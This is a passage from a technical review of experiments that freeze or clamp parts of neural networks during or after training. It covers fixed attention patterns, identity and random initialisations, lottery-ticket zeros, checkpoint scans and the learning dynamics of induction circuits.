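The mean does far better than zero at recognising named entities, which suggests that much of the heads' contribution there is a fixed mixing of nearby words. The identity pattern does no better than zero, even though the heads still transform each token's own vector. The stronger models lost more performance from the replacement, and the drop was larger on predicting masked words, the task most of these models were trained on, so the results don't justify concluding that attention hardly matters, even in a finished model.

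In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) made the same replacement during training. They trained a language model with 124 million weights and 144 attention heads on 2.46 billion tokens. Partway through, they fixed the attention patterns of the 36 heads whose patterns varied least between inputs. These heads' value and output matrices kept training, as did the rest of the network.

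When Li and colleagues fixed the patterns between 25% and 60% of the way through training, final perplexity was about 0.7% higher than in the baseline run. Fixing them at 75% raised it by 0.9%, and fixing them at the end, with no training left, raised it by 8.2%. The rest of the network can evidently compensate for most of the damage if it has time, so the same replacement can do much less damage during training than in finished models, such as those Hassid and colleagues tested.

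At the halfway point, Li and colleagues compared the mean with other ways of fixing half of the heads, keeping the number of training tokens the same:

| Treatment of half the heads | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mean pattern, heads with the least variable attention | 2.50% |
| Removed, same selection rule | 3.03% |
| Mean pattern, heads chosen at random | 3.63% |

Freezing a head's attention pattern at its mean works better than removing the head, which is equivalent to a zero pattern, but choosing the wrong heads does more harm than choosing the wrong value. Li and colleagues also tried removing the heads whose outputs had the least effect on the loss, as estimated from gradients. After longer training with ordinary attention, this gave lower perplexity than fixing the least variable heads at their means. How much a head's pattern varies does not determine whether the model needs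 that head, so the best heads to freeze at a mean are not necessarily the best ones to freeze at zero.

Fixing attention patterns also affected what the network could learn later. Li and colleagues trained several versions of the model to retrieve values from lists of eight key-value pairs, then tested them on 64 pairs in a text of the same length. The version with a quarter of its heads fixed at their means scored 54.4%, compared with 26% to 29% for ordinary attention and for two versions with heads removed. Removing heads worked better when the text grew longer but the number of pairs did not, and neither difference would have been visible from perplexity alone.

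### Which data, and which checkpoint

The data used to compute the mean seem to matter little. Hassid and colleagues computed mean patterns from each task's own training set and from an unrelated set of sentence pairs, and the scores differed by at most 0.01. Li and colleagues needed only 32 sequences to compute their mean. These results are for mean attention patterns on ordinary English text, where many heads attend mainly by position. A head that looks up a particular earlier word has no such typical pattern, and its mean would combine the patterns for many different words.

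The checkpoint matters more, particularly early in training. Attention scores are usually close to zero at initialisation, so a mean pattern taken at step 0 is nearly uniform and contains nothing the head learned. A quarter of the way through Li and colleagues' run, the steady heads were mostly established. Of the 36 selected at that point, 30 or 31 were still selected at the halfway mark. Using the quarter mark instead of the halfway mark raised the perplexity penalty only from 0.66% to 0.77%. Letting the fixed patterns train further, while keeping them the same for every input, improved perplexity by just 0.01%.

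Even random patterns were tolerable in a small share of the heads. Li and colleagues tried five kinds of fixed pattern, including random preferences for certain positions and distances. With a quarter of the heads fixed, all five ended between 0.66% and 0.78% above the baseline. With half fixed, they ended between 2.6% and 3.3% above it, and the mean was best. Random patterns in every head from the start, as in MixiT, ruined retrieval. The results probably differ because most of Li and colleagues' heads had already trained and could still respond to the input.

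### What a redraw breaks

Before training starts, a new random draw is statistically equivalent to the initial value, because both come from the same distribution and no other weight has adapted to either. Freezing a component at either value at step 0 must therefore give the same average result over many seeds.

After training, resetting a layer to its initial weights can reduce accuracy less than resetting it to a new random draw. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers, reset one layer at a time in each of these two ways, and tested the networks without further training. In a small fully connected network that recognised handwritten digits, a new draw in any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Restoring the initial weights was just as harmful in the first layer, but had little effect in the others.

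A trained layer is its initial weights plus a learned change, which helps to explain why restoring those weights differs from using a new draw. If the change is half as large as the initial weights and unrelated to them in direction, the trained weights have a cosine similarity of 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, with the initial weights and roughly zero with a new draw. Later layers that can use the trained layer's output may therefore still be able to use the output of its initial weights, whereas a new draw represents the input in an effectively unrelated way. This doesn't predict which layers will be sensitive. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between how far a layer had moved from its initial weights and the damage from resetting it.

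In residual networks, by contrast, most blocks that could be reset to their initial weights with little harm could also be reset to a new random draw. This is probably because each block adds its output to an unchanged copy of its input, and the copy dominated the sum. These blocks could be reset individually, but resetting them all at once usually did serious damage.

All of these resets happened after training, so they can't show whether a layer had to learn. Zhang and colleagues did include one comparison made during training, in which they either froze a set of residual blocks at their initial values or removed them. Removing a residual block has the same effect as holding its added output at zero. The table gives error rates on two image datasets, the second much harder:

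| Network | Dataset | Nothing frozen | Frozen at initial values | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet101 | CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| ResNet152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34.74% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 32.78% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 31.74% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

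(The last column repeats because removing the blocks leaves the same small network each time.) Zhang and colleagues conclude that the random blocks are needed for accuracy on ImageNet. This fits the results for the two deeper networks, where random blocks beat removal by more than five points. In ResNet50, however, random blocks do worse than removal on both datasets. A frozen random component can therefore lower accuracy, and detecting this requires a run with the component frozen at zero.

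### Identity matrices

The effect of freezing a matrix at the identity, which looks like the most neutral value, depends on which other parts can train. The attention score between two tokens is xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K·xⱼ, so only the product of the query and key matrices matters. Bietti and colleagues could fix their query matrices to the identity without restricting the functions available, because the trainable key matrix could still produce any product. A frozen random square matrix would also have worked, since such a matrix is almost always invertible. In an ordinary head, the query matrix has far fewer rows than columns, so freezing it at any value limits which features of the current token can affect the scores.

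If the query and key matrices are frozen at the identity, the attention score is xᵢ·xⱼ, which is usually highest between a token and itself. The head then mostly returns the token's own vector, which the residual connection already supplies. Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, compared freezing attention at the identity with freezing it at random values in a Turkish–English translation model of 213 million weights. The fully trained model scored 24.3 BLEU. Freezing all the attention matrices at random values lowered the score to 22.3, and freezing them at the identity lowered it to 19.4.

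For the feed-forward layers, the scores were 23.2 with random weights and 22.9 with identity-like ones. Bogoychev's text describes the identity version as marginally better, but the results table shows the opposite. Each version has only one score, so a gap of 0.3 is too small to show which is better. The versions also differ in how many hidden units they can use. These layers expand each vector from 1,024 entries to 4,096, so the identity version can use only a quarter of the hidden units.

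The random runs in the same paper show that ranking components by freezing them one at a time can be misleading. Freezing either attention or the feed-forward layers lowered the translation model's score by at most 2 BLEU points, but freezing both lowered it to 4.4, because each had compensated for the other when only one was frozen. In a separate language model, freezing the embeddings at random values did the most harm, raising perplexity from 37 to 118, compared with 48 for attention and 50 for the feed-forward layers.

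### Zeros that carry information

When researchers use a finished run to choose which weights to freeze at zero, the choice carries information from that run, even though zero seems unable to contain anything learned. The clearest example comes from work on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that train well on their own. To find one, researchers train a network, select the weights that ended up closest to zero, return all the others to their initial values and train again with the selected weights frozen at zero.

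Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) compared freezing selected weights at zero with freezing them at their initial values in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They used a three-layer network for handwritten digits and three small convolutional networks, with two, four and six convolutional layers, for CIFAR-10. Over five runs of each, zero gave significantly better accuracy, except when they froze a very large share of the weights. The initial values could then do better, perhaps because so many zeros leave too few working connections.

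Their explanation is that weights that end up small were mostly moving towards zero anyway, so setting them to zero does part of the training in advance. To test this, they froze each selected weight at zero if it had moved towards zero in the first run, and at its initial value otherwise. This matched freezing them all at zero when few weights were frozen, and beat it when many were. Putting the same number of zeros in random places among the selected weights did worse, so the benefit came from matching the direction of learning. Zeroing only the weights that had moved away from zero did worst, even worse than freezing every selected weight at its initial value.

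Zhou and colleagues also found that a good choice of zeros can replace much of training. They left every other weight at its initial value, trained none of them, and measured accuracy, which would be 10% by chance:

| Network | Weights | Trained normally | Untrained, zeros chosen from a finished run | Untrained, zeros chosen by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers | 266,000 | 97.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |
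| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 4.3 million | 69.2% | 22.3% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 2.4 million | 75.4% | 23.7% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 78.3% | 24.0% | 65.3% |

The choice of which weights to set to zero also depends on the original random draw. When Zhou and colleagues gave the remaining weights new random values before retraining, the subnetworks trained less well. Most of this decline disappeared if each new value had the same sign as the old one. These networks were small, and Zhou and colleagues note that the original lottery-ticket procedure had already failed on a residual network trained on ImageNet.

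Using the end of the baseline run to choose which weights are "unimportant" can bias a freezing experiment. If the network then learns well with those weights frozen at zero, part of the reason may be that the choice of weights already contains information about the solution the baseline run reached. Freezing an equal number of randomly chosen weights is a first check. Zhou and colleagues' reversed version is a stricter check because it uses information from the same finished run but deliberately applies it in reverse.

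## What does holding a component at a trained checkpoint show?

Researchers hold a component at a trained checkpoint for two purposes. In some experiments, they freeze it at step s to measure what its later learning adds. In others, they restart training with the component already set to weights from a later step, or from a separate run, to measure how much its slow development had been delaying the rest of the network.

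In the two-weight model, both designs can use the same values of *a*. The baseline run takes 30 steps to reach ab = 0.81, and the frozen runs take:

| Step the value comes from | Value of *a* | Steps if *a* stops there | Steps if *a* has that value from step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 240 | 235 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 54 | 45 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 30 | 20 |
| End of training | 1.00 | 30 | 16 |

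Stopping *a* at step 30 does no harm, because the baseline run has almost finished by then. Supplying the same value at step 0 shortens training by a third. A supplied value improves on the baseline only if it comes from about step 24 or later. Here a later value is never worse than an earlier one, though in transformers it can be.

Experiments that stop training a component usually do so at several steps. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze the recurrent layers of a small model at successive points in training and found that its attention layers quickly took on more of the retrieval each time. Other experiments supply a component that is already trained, and their results depend on where that component comes from.

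### Attention patterns from successive checkpoints

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million weights (not counting embeddings) on synthetic biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. A biography gave one sentence to each attribute, in random order. The person's name and the type of attribute always came before the value, so the model had to recall a fact about that person to predict it. Memorising whole sentences was not enough, because the researchers tested the model on sentence templates it had never seen used for that person.

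The model first quickly learned how common each value was. Its loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model whose predictions are based only on these frequencies, with no information about any individual. It learned facts about particular people only after this plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the plateau lasted until attention heads learned to fetch information from the name. They tested this with a method they call attention patching:

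1. Train a reference model and save checkpoints.
2. Restart training from the same initial weights.
3. Show each batch to both the new model and one fixed checkpoint of the reference model.
4. At every layer, replace the new model's attention pattern with the one the reference model computes for the same text.
5. Train the rest of the new model as usual, without sending gradients into the reference model.

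The supplied patterns still vary with the text, unlike a mean pattern. What stays fixed is the way the reference model produces them.

The new model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the reference model's plateau. In general, the longer the reference model had trained, the faster the new model learned. Most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the plateau, when the reference model's loss barely changed. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were significantly worse than those of the untrained model.

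### Why slightly trained patterns did worse than untrained ones

An untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly, so some of it goes to the name. In the first thousand steps, the reference model mostly learned which values are common for each attribute. This requires distinguishing attributes, such as birthplace and university, and the name doesn't help with that. When the model predicted the start of a value, it attended less to the name and relied on the words that identify the attribute.

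This affects learning as well as prediction, because a head scales the error signal it passes back to each token by the attention that token received. If attention to the name falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the signal reaching it through that head falls to a fifth. The model stores facts about a person largely by processing the name, so the layers that do this then get little signal to learn from. The reference model recovered because its attention kept changing, which can't happen in a model held to the attention patterns of step 1,000.

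Zucchet and colleagues support this explanation by measuring attention to the name, which was low early on and rose throughout the plateau. They acknowledge that the measurement is only correlational and that it ignores the value vectors (attending to a token has no effect if its value vector is zero). A more direct test would be to increase the share of attention that the step-1,000 patterns give to the name and check whether the handicap disappears.

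Gopalani and Hu ran a test much like this in their one-layer transformer that summed neighbouring numbers. The network learned faster when they multiplied attention to the relevant positions by 10 from the start, and stayed on the plateau for much longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2. This makes the explanation for the biographies more plausible, though the tasks are very different.

An early checkpoint is therefore a poor choice of neutral value. The reference model's attention patterns from step 1,000 do harm, although they could be mistaken for a barely trained control because the model could recall almost no facts at that point. Comparing them with patterns from after the plateau would exaggerate the benefit of the later ones, because part of the gap would come from that harm. The untrained patterns are a better control, and the baseline run is still needed to show whether supplying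 a pattern saves any time overall.

Besides directing attention well, the late patterns may give the new model some information about the people it is trained on. By the end of its run, the reference model has learned facts about the same people, and its attention in the upper layers depends on vectors that contain those facts. Taking the patterns from a reference model trained on different people would rule this out. Zucchet and colleagues also used only one seed for each patching run, although their main training runs varied little over five seeds.

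### Which part to supply

Holding a part at its trained value from the start helps only if learning that part was delaying the rest of the network. Gopalani and Hu retrained their network with different parts held at their final values. The plateau disappeared when they held the query and key matrices, together with the embeddings and normalisation that feed them. Also holding the value and output matrices made learning slightly faster. The plateau remained when they instead held the feed-forward layer, or the embeddings and output layer. Only the attention weights removed the plateau, although the network needs all of these parts and all came from the same successful run.

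### Swapping layers without retraining

Many of the researchers who introduced clamping later used trained weights to study how two strategies develop in one network. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image. One of the two characters always shared the query's class. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

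The network can solve this task by in-context learning, using examples in the input without changing its weights. It finds the image that matches the query and copies the label beside it. It can also memorise which label belongs to each class, look for that label in the input and copy it. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the two labels in the input so that the strategies would give different answers. In-context learning emerged first and dominated for a while, then faded as CIWL took over. The two coexisted from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

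To find out which layer caused the change, Singh and colleagues swapped layers between saved checkpoints. Replacing a checkpoint's second-layer and output weights with those from the end of training hardly affected its behaviour, except during the initial plateau. But when they held the embeddings and first layer at one checkpoint and took the rest of the network from later ones, the behaviour stopped changing. The switch between strategies therefore came from the first layer, whose heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second layer copied labels under both strategies.

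As with Zhang and colleagues' resets, no training followed these swaps. They show that second-layer weights from different stages function similarly in a finished network, but not whether those weights would help a new first layer learn.

### A window for in-context learning

For the retraining experiment, Singh and colleagues assigned new labels to the classes in every sequence, so memorised labels were useless and only in-context learning could work. A network trained from scratch on this data got stuck on a long plateau. When they held the second-layer and output weights at their final values from the standard run, the rest of the network learned quickly. This is surprising because the standard run had ended with CIWL, a strategy that fails on the new data.

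The result could mean that learning CIWL builds a second layer that in-context learning can also use, or that the second layer kept something from the period when the standard run relied on in-context learning. The latter would be path dependence, in which weights reflect the route training took as well as where it ended.

Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network only on sequences in which in-context learning could never help. The correct label was present, but no image in the input matched the query. They took the second-layer and output weights from different points in this CIWL-only run, held each set fixed in turn, and trained the rest on the data that requires in-context learning:

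| Source of the frozen weights | Learning on data that requires in-context learning |
|---|---|
| None (everything trains from scratch) | Long plateau |
| End of the standard run | Fast |
| CIWL-only run, before about 9.8 million sequences | None |
| CIWL-only run, about 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences | Succeeds |
| CIWL-only run, after about 31.5 million sequences | None |

With 32 sequences per batch, the window runs from about step 306,000 to step 984,000. Success within the window can't be a remnant of earlier in-context learning, because the data did not favour it. Before the window, the second layer has presumably not learned to copy labels well enough. Singh and colleagues think the layer has become too specialised in CIWL after the window.

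The table also supports their concern about path dependence. Late weights from the standard run help, while those from the CIWL-only run do not, even though both networks rely on CIWL by then. The earlier phase of in-context learning may have kept the standard run's second layer reusable. The training data could also explain the difference, since in-context learning remained possible in the standard data until the end. The two runs differ in both respects, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

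In another experiment, Singh and colleagues took whole checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training on the standard data with nothing frozen. In-context learning appeared temporarily when they started from early checkpoints, but never from later ones. This tests whether having already learned CIWL prevents a network from learning in-context learning. It provides little evidence about the second layer alone, because the first layer also began with weights suited to CIWL.

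### Is a useful middle stage common?

A similar window appears in work on distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024), Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues trained networks to find which six of 100 inputs determine an answer. The answer depends on the product of the six, so no single input helps predict it on its own. The teacher solved the task in a sudden transition between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. Small students learned from one intermediate teacher checkpoint for a million steps, then from the final teacher. They reached 100% accuracy only when the intermediate checkpoint came from the middle of the transition, at 10.2 million steps, rather than from its beginning or end.

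During the transition, the teacher's outputs correlated with each of the six relevant inputs separately, which helped the student identify those inputs. These correlations faded once the teacher had learned the task. The experiment shows how a less accurate checkpoint can contain useful information that the final one lacks, but it isn't direct evidence about frozen components, because no part of the student is frozen.

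A source network doesn't have to be good at the task. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small model until its test performance was well above chance but far from optimal, then used its embeddings to initialise a larger network. The larger network generalised without first going through a long period of memorising. The transferred embeddings were only starting values and could change during training.

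Parts from a fully trained network can help a new network or harm it. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), Li, Tian and colleagues gave a new image classifier the attention patterns of a network pretrained to reconstruct images. The classifier reached 85.1% accuracy, against 83.0% when trained from scratch. Accuracy rose to 85.6% when the patterns came from the same pretrained network after further training on classification. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026), Qin, Yang and colleagues tried 20 pretrained networks from 11 families. Copying attention weights from seven families helped, but copying from the other four made the new network worse than one trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 percentage points.

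Those four families had architectural features that the new network lacked, such as extra scaling or normalisation. Adding these features, with random initial weights, turned the losses into gains for all four, although they did not improve training from scratch. Supplied weights can therefore fail because they don't match the network that receives them. This can happen even when the architectures are identical, since Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that trained first-layer weights helped much less when they came from a different random seed.

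### How to scan checkpoints

A checkpoint scan repeats the same freezing experiment with values from many points in a run. It has to vary both r, the step the value comes from, and s, the last step before the freeze. Runs with r = s freeze a component at its current value, while runs with s = 0 and r above 0 supply a trained component from the start. Zucchet and colleagues tried both r and s at 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 steps, which covers both designs and the combinations between them. The results from this wider set agreed with their main experiment.

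Final losses from different values of s are hard to compare, because a later freeze leaves less time to learn, often at a lower learning rate. Zucchet and colleagues' default schedule lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve almost to zero over 16,000 steps, so the last 8,000 steps account for less than a fifth of the learning rate summed over the run. Each run that begins patching at step s therefore needs a comparison run that continues from the same checkpoint, on the same schedule, with its own attention. Zucchet and colleagues also reset the optimiser whenever patching began, and still saw the loss jump in some runs. The comparison run should include the same reset.

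Checkpoints need to be close together wherever the network changes quickly. The harmful attention patterns came from steps 500 and 1,000. In a later experiment, Zucchet and colleagues took reference patterns only every 2,000 steps, which they note was too coarse to detect such an effect. The whole transition in Panigrahi and colleagues' teacher took about 5% of its 20 million steps. Measurements of the component, such as how much attention a head pays to the relevant token, are a better guide to spacing than the loss.

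Singh and colleagues found the edges of their window by binary search, repeatedly testing the midpoint between a checkpoint that failed and one that worked. This is efficient if there is only one window, but it can miss a second, so it's better to scan the whole run coarsely first. The limits of 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences can't be assumed to hold for other runs, because changing the initial weights shifted when in-context learning faded in the standard setup. With several seeds, it makes more sense to compare checkpoints from the same stage of development than from the same step.

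Weights often grow during training, and growth alone can make a later checkpoint look better. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained an image classifier to memorise random labels and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint they kept a single type of weight, reset the others to their initial values, and trained on a new set of random labels. Keeping only the last layer made the new training faster. But the norm of that layer (the overall size of its weights) had grown almost 24-fold over 45 epochs, and scaling it back to its initial value removed the advantage. The norm of the convolutional layers had grown by only 14%, and their advantage remained after rescaling.

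A scan with frozen weights needs the same control, even though Yu and Guth let the retained weights go on training. In the two-weight model, a trained *a* differs from its initial value only in size, so size accounts for the entire benefit. The control is harder to interpret in an attention head, because shrinking the query and key matrices also makes attention more even and may destroy what the head has learned to do. Scaling the initial weights up to the trained norm gives a second comparison, which shows the effect of size without learned content.

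The results of a scan are specific to the weights tested, the run they came from, and the data on which the rest of the network trains. "The trained component" is too vague a name for those weights. If Singh and colleagues had tested only the last checkpoint of the CIWL-only run, they would have concluded that its second layer was useless for in-context learning. Testing only the checkpoint at 20 million sequences would have led them to the opposite conclusion. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would not have solved the problem, because that loss measures how well the second layer works with the first layer it trained alongside, on the task they were both learning.

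## Should the weights or the activations be held fixed?

Freezing a component's weights doesn't fix what the component does in the network. Its output depends on its inputs, which keep changing while earlier parts of the network train. The output is also useful only if later layers can use the directions it is written in, which untrained layers still have to learn to do. Researchers can avoid both problems by setting the activations directly, but the network might never produce those activations by itself.

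### The same function in different directions

In 2024, Singh and colleagues clamped activations rather than weights because they found that trained weights from different networks were not interchangeable. They used two-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. The networks had to match a query image to one of two labelled examples. There were 50 image classes and five possible labels, which were assigned at random in every sequence.

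They first trained three networks, from random seeds 5, 6 and 7. All three developed induction circuits, with several previous-token heads in the first layer. They then started new networks from seed 5 and froze everything up to the end of the first layer at the final weights of one of the trained networks. The second layer learned much faster when these weights came from seed 5 than when they came from seed 6 or 7, although all three trained first layers performed the function an induction circuit needs. Input drift can't explain the gap, because everything before the second layer was frozen.

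The donors represent the same information differently. A previous-token head writes its information as a pattern across 64 numbers, and many patterns would work equally well, provided the second layer reads the pattern the head uses.

This freedom has an exact form. Let h be the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer, and let Q be a matrix that rotates it without changing its length. Multiply the output of everything that writes to the stream by Q, and replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ. If the normalisation N only rescales the vector by its overall size, as RMSNorm does, each reading matrix gets the same result as before:

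(WQᵀ)·N(Qh) = WQᵀQ·N(h) = W·N(h)

The compression method *SliceGPT* (2024) relies on this property, under the name computational invariance. Singh and colleagues' networks use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), this subtraction commutes with Q only if Q maps the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. That still leaves a lot of freedom in choosing Q in 64 dimensions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) removes the restriction by rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm and moving the subtraction into neighbouring matrices.

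Putting a donor layer into a new network rotates the signal that layer writes without rotating the directions the next layer reads. For example, suppose the first layer writes a signal along (1, 0) and the second layer reads along (1, 0). If the written signal is rotated by 90 degrees, it lies along (0, 1) and the second layer receives nothing, although the first layer's output still contains the same information.

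The second layer starts from random weights with every donor, so it hasn't learned any donor's directions. But the seed-5 donor originally trained alongside a second layer with these same starting weights. The donor's error signal passed through them, so it probably learned to write in directions to which they already responded. The other donors adapted to different starting weights. Two unrelated directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/√64, or 0.125, so the new second layer would initially receive a weak signal from those donors.

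### How different are the directions?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) measured this mismatch in nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations from a set of learned features, on one copy and applied it to the others. In most layers, it reconstructed their activations worse than predicting the mean would. After a single fitted rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of their variance. The fitted rotations were about as far from the identity matrix as random rotations would be, with an average distance of 31.99 against an expected 32.00.

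Rotation doesn't account for all of the difference between copies. Even after rotation, the activity of matching features had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. McCann also didn't train new layers on top of frozen donors. To test whether direction explains Singh and colleagues' result, one could rotate the output of the seed-6 donor to match that of the seed-5 donor before passing it to the new second layer. If it does, most of the gap should disappear.

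Using the right seed may not be enough, because directions also change during a run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, McCann found a rotation about half as far from the identity as the rotations between seeds. An autoencoder trained on one of these checkpoints failed on the other until McCann applied the rotation. In a checkpoint scan, a donor from late in training could therefore do worse than expected because its output directions differ from the recipient's, even if its function has improved.

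Freezing the embeddings and output matrices does little to keep a network's internal directions the same across training runs. McCann trained a small transformer on sequences of brackets, then trained four more with the first one's final embeddings and output matrices frozen. The internal directions still differed by rotations of 9.4 to 10.7, compared with 11.3 for random rotations.

### Clamping an induction circuit

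Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies information about that token into the current token's vector.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right directions.
4. It matches the query with the correct key.
5. It copies the corresponding value, the label, to the output.

They then trained networks with some of these steps supplied from the start. To keep the circuit simple, they studied a network whose only active second-layer head was head 3.

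| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and drop |
| Full first layer | Steps 3 to 5 | Plateau, then a much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Matching, including the first layer | Reading values and copying | Smooth exponential fall |
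| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Reading queries and keys, and matching | Close to exponential |

The first clamp made one first-layer head give all its attention to the preceding token. This fixes only the head's attention pattern. The value and output matrices still train, as they did when Li and colleagues gave their language model fixed patterns, so the network has to learn what to copy.

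Clamping the full first layer takes two forward passes. Suppose the sequence is A, 0, B, 1, A, where the letters are images and the digits are labels. In the first pass, the second layer receives A, A, 0, B, A. Each position contains the previous token, except the first, which has none, and the last, which keeps the query image. The program records the resulting attention patterns, and in the second pass the second layer applies them to the original sequence. It can therefore locate a label by the image before it, then copy the label.

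They supplied matching by making head 3 give all its attention to the correct label. They supplied copying by using head 3's attention scores for the two labels as the network's output scores, and setting the output scores for all other labels to −10⁹.

Singh and colleagues reason that if a part learns exponentially when everything else is supplied, it probably doesn't contain several pieces whose learning depends on one another. Copying meets this test. Matching and the first layer together do not, but matching alone comes close when the first layer is also supplied. They conclude that the plateau and sudden drop come from three interacting subcircuits: the first layer, query-key matching, and copying. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy. The result held across five initialisation seeds, but it is inferred from the shapes of the loss curves.

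The division also helps explain why different data delay the drop. More image classes made only matching slower to learn, and more labels made only copying slower. Clamping only the first layer hid this distinction, because both changes then slowed learning. These results reproduced across most seeds, though in some of them ordinary training was as fast with 15 labels as with 10.

### When a correct clamp does harm

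Clamping the previous-token pattern in one or several first-layer heads made little difference to learning. Clamping it in all eight slowed learning severely, even though previous-token attention is what the circuit needs from that layer.

The other heads were probably doing something else. In a finished network with all eight second-layer heads active, Singh and colleagues removed either the three previous-token heads or the other five first-layer heads. In each case, they kept either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors as they had been before the removal:

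| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns kept | Accuracy with values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| Other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The three previous-token heads help determine where the second layer attends, while the other five affect what it copies. Forcing all eight to attend to the previous token prevents those five from attending elsewhere. Singh and colleagues suggest that this makes copying harder to learn, but they did not investigate further. If they are right, a clamp can supply the right computation and still hinder learning by displacing another one.

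A pattern that is wrong for every input can also help. In another set of runs, with the other second-layer heads left active, the researchers divided one head's attention between the two labels in different proportions. The loss fell exponentially when all of the attention was on the correct label, and also when all of it was on the wrong label. In the second case, the network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. With an equal split, the head gave no information about the answer, and the usual plateau and drop returned as the other heads learned the task. The shape of the loss curve depended on how much information the pattern gave about the answer, and the network could use that information in a way the researchers hadn't planned.

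### Training with one second-layer head

Singh and colleagues produced the single-head network by switching off seven of the eight second-layer heads throughout training. They repeated this with a different head left on each time, always starting from the same initial weights. Every head could learn the task alone, with nearly perfect training accuracy, but the sudden drop in loss came later than in the full network.

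Removing heads after training gives different results. In the trained full network, removing head 3 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. With only head 3 active, accuracy was 98%, but with only head 2 it was 75%. Head 2 can learn to do the whole task, but training pushes it less strongly to do so when head 3 is already doing most of the task.

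Head 3 learned fastest alone and also emerged first in the full network, but the other heads did not keep the same order. Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was third slowest alone. How fast a head learns alone is therefore an unreliable guide to when it emerges in the full network. When head 3 trained with any one of the other heads, the loss curve was already close to the full network's.

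### Three factors that must grow together

In Singh and colleagues' three-vector model, the vectors a, b and c stand for the three subcircuits, and the network has to reproduce the products of their true values a\*, b\* and c\*:

L = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (aᵢ\*bⱼ\*cₖ\* − aᵢbⱼcₖ)²

If b and c are already at their true values, the loss simplifies to

L = ½ ‖b\*‖²‖c\*‖² ‖a\* − a‖²

As in the two-weight model with one weight frozen, the remaining error then shrinks exponentially from the start.

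For a worked example, let each vector have one entry with a true value of 1, starting at 0.1, and use a learning rate of 0.1. When all three train, they stay equal. Call their shared value x. For small steps, its growth per step is approximately

Δx = η·x²·(1 − x³)

While x is small, the factor x² makes progress very slow. With two trainable factors and the third held at 1, the corresponding factor is x. With only one trainable factor, there is no such factor. The approximate times for the product to reach 0.81 are:

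| Trainable factors | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 steps | 17 steps |
| Two | 30 steps | 53 steps |
| Three | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |

Starting all three factors ten times smaller makes learning about ten times slower, while the same change barely slows a model with a single factor. In the 100-step run, the loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.492 in the first 50 steps, then drops below 0.02 by the end.

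Singh and colleagues' saddle proof explains the longer plateau geometrically. Near the point where all three vectors are zero, moving a distance ε in a helpful direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε³. With only two vectors, the reduction is proportional to ε², which is much larger when ε is small.

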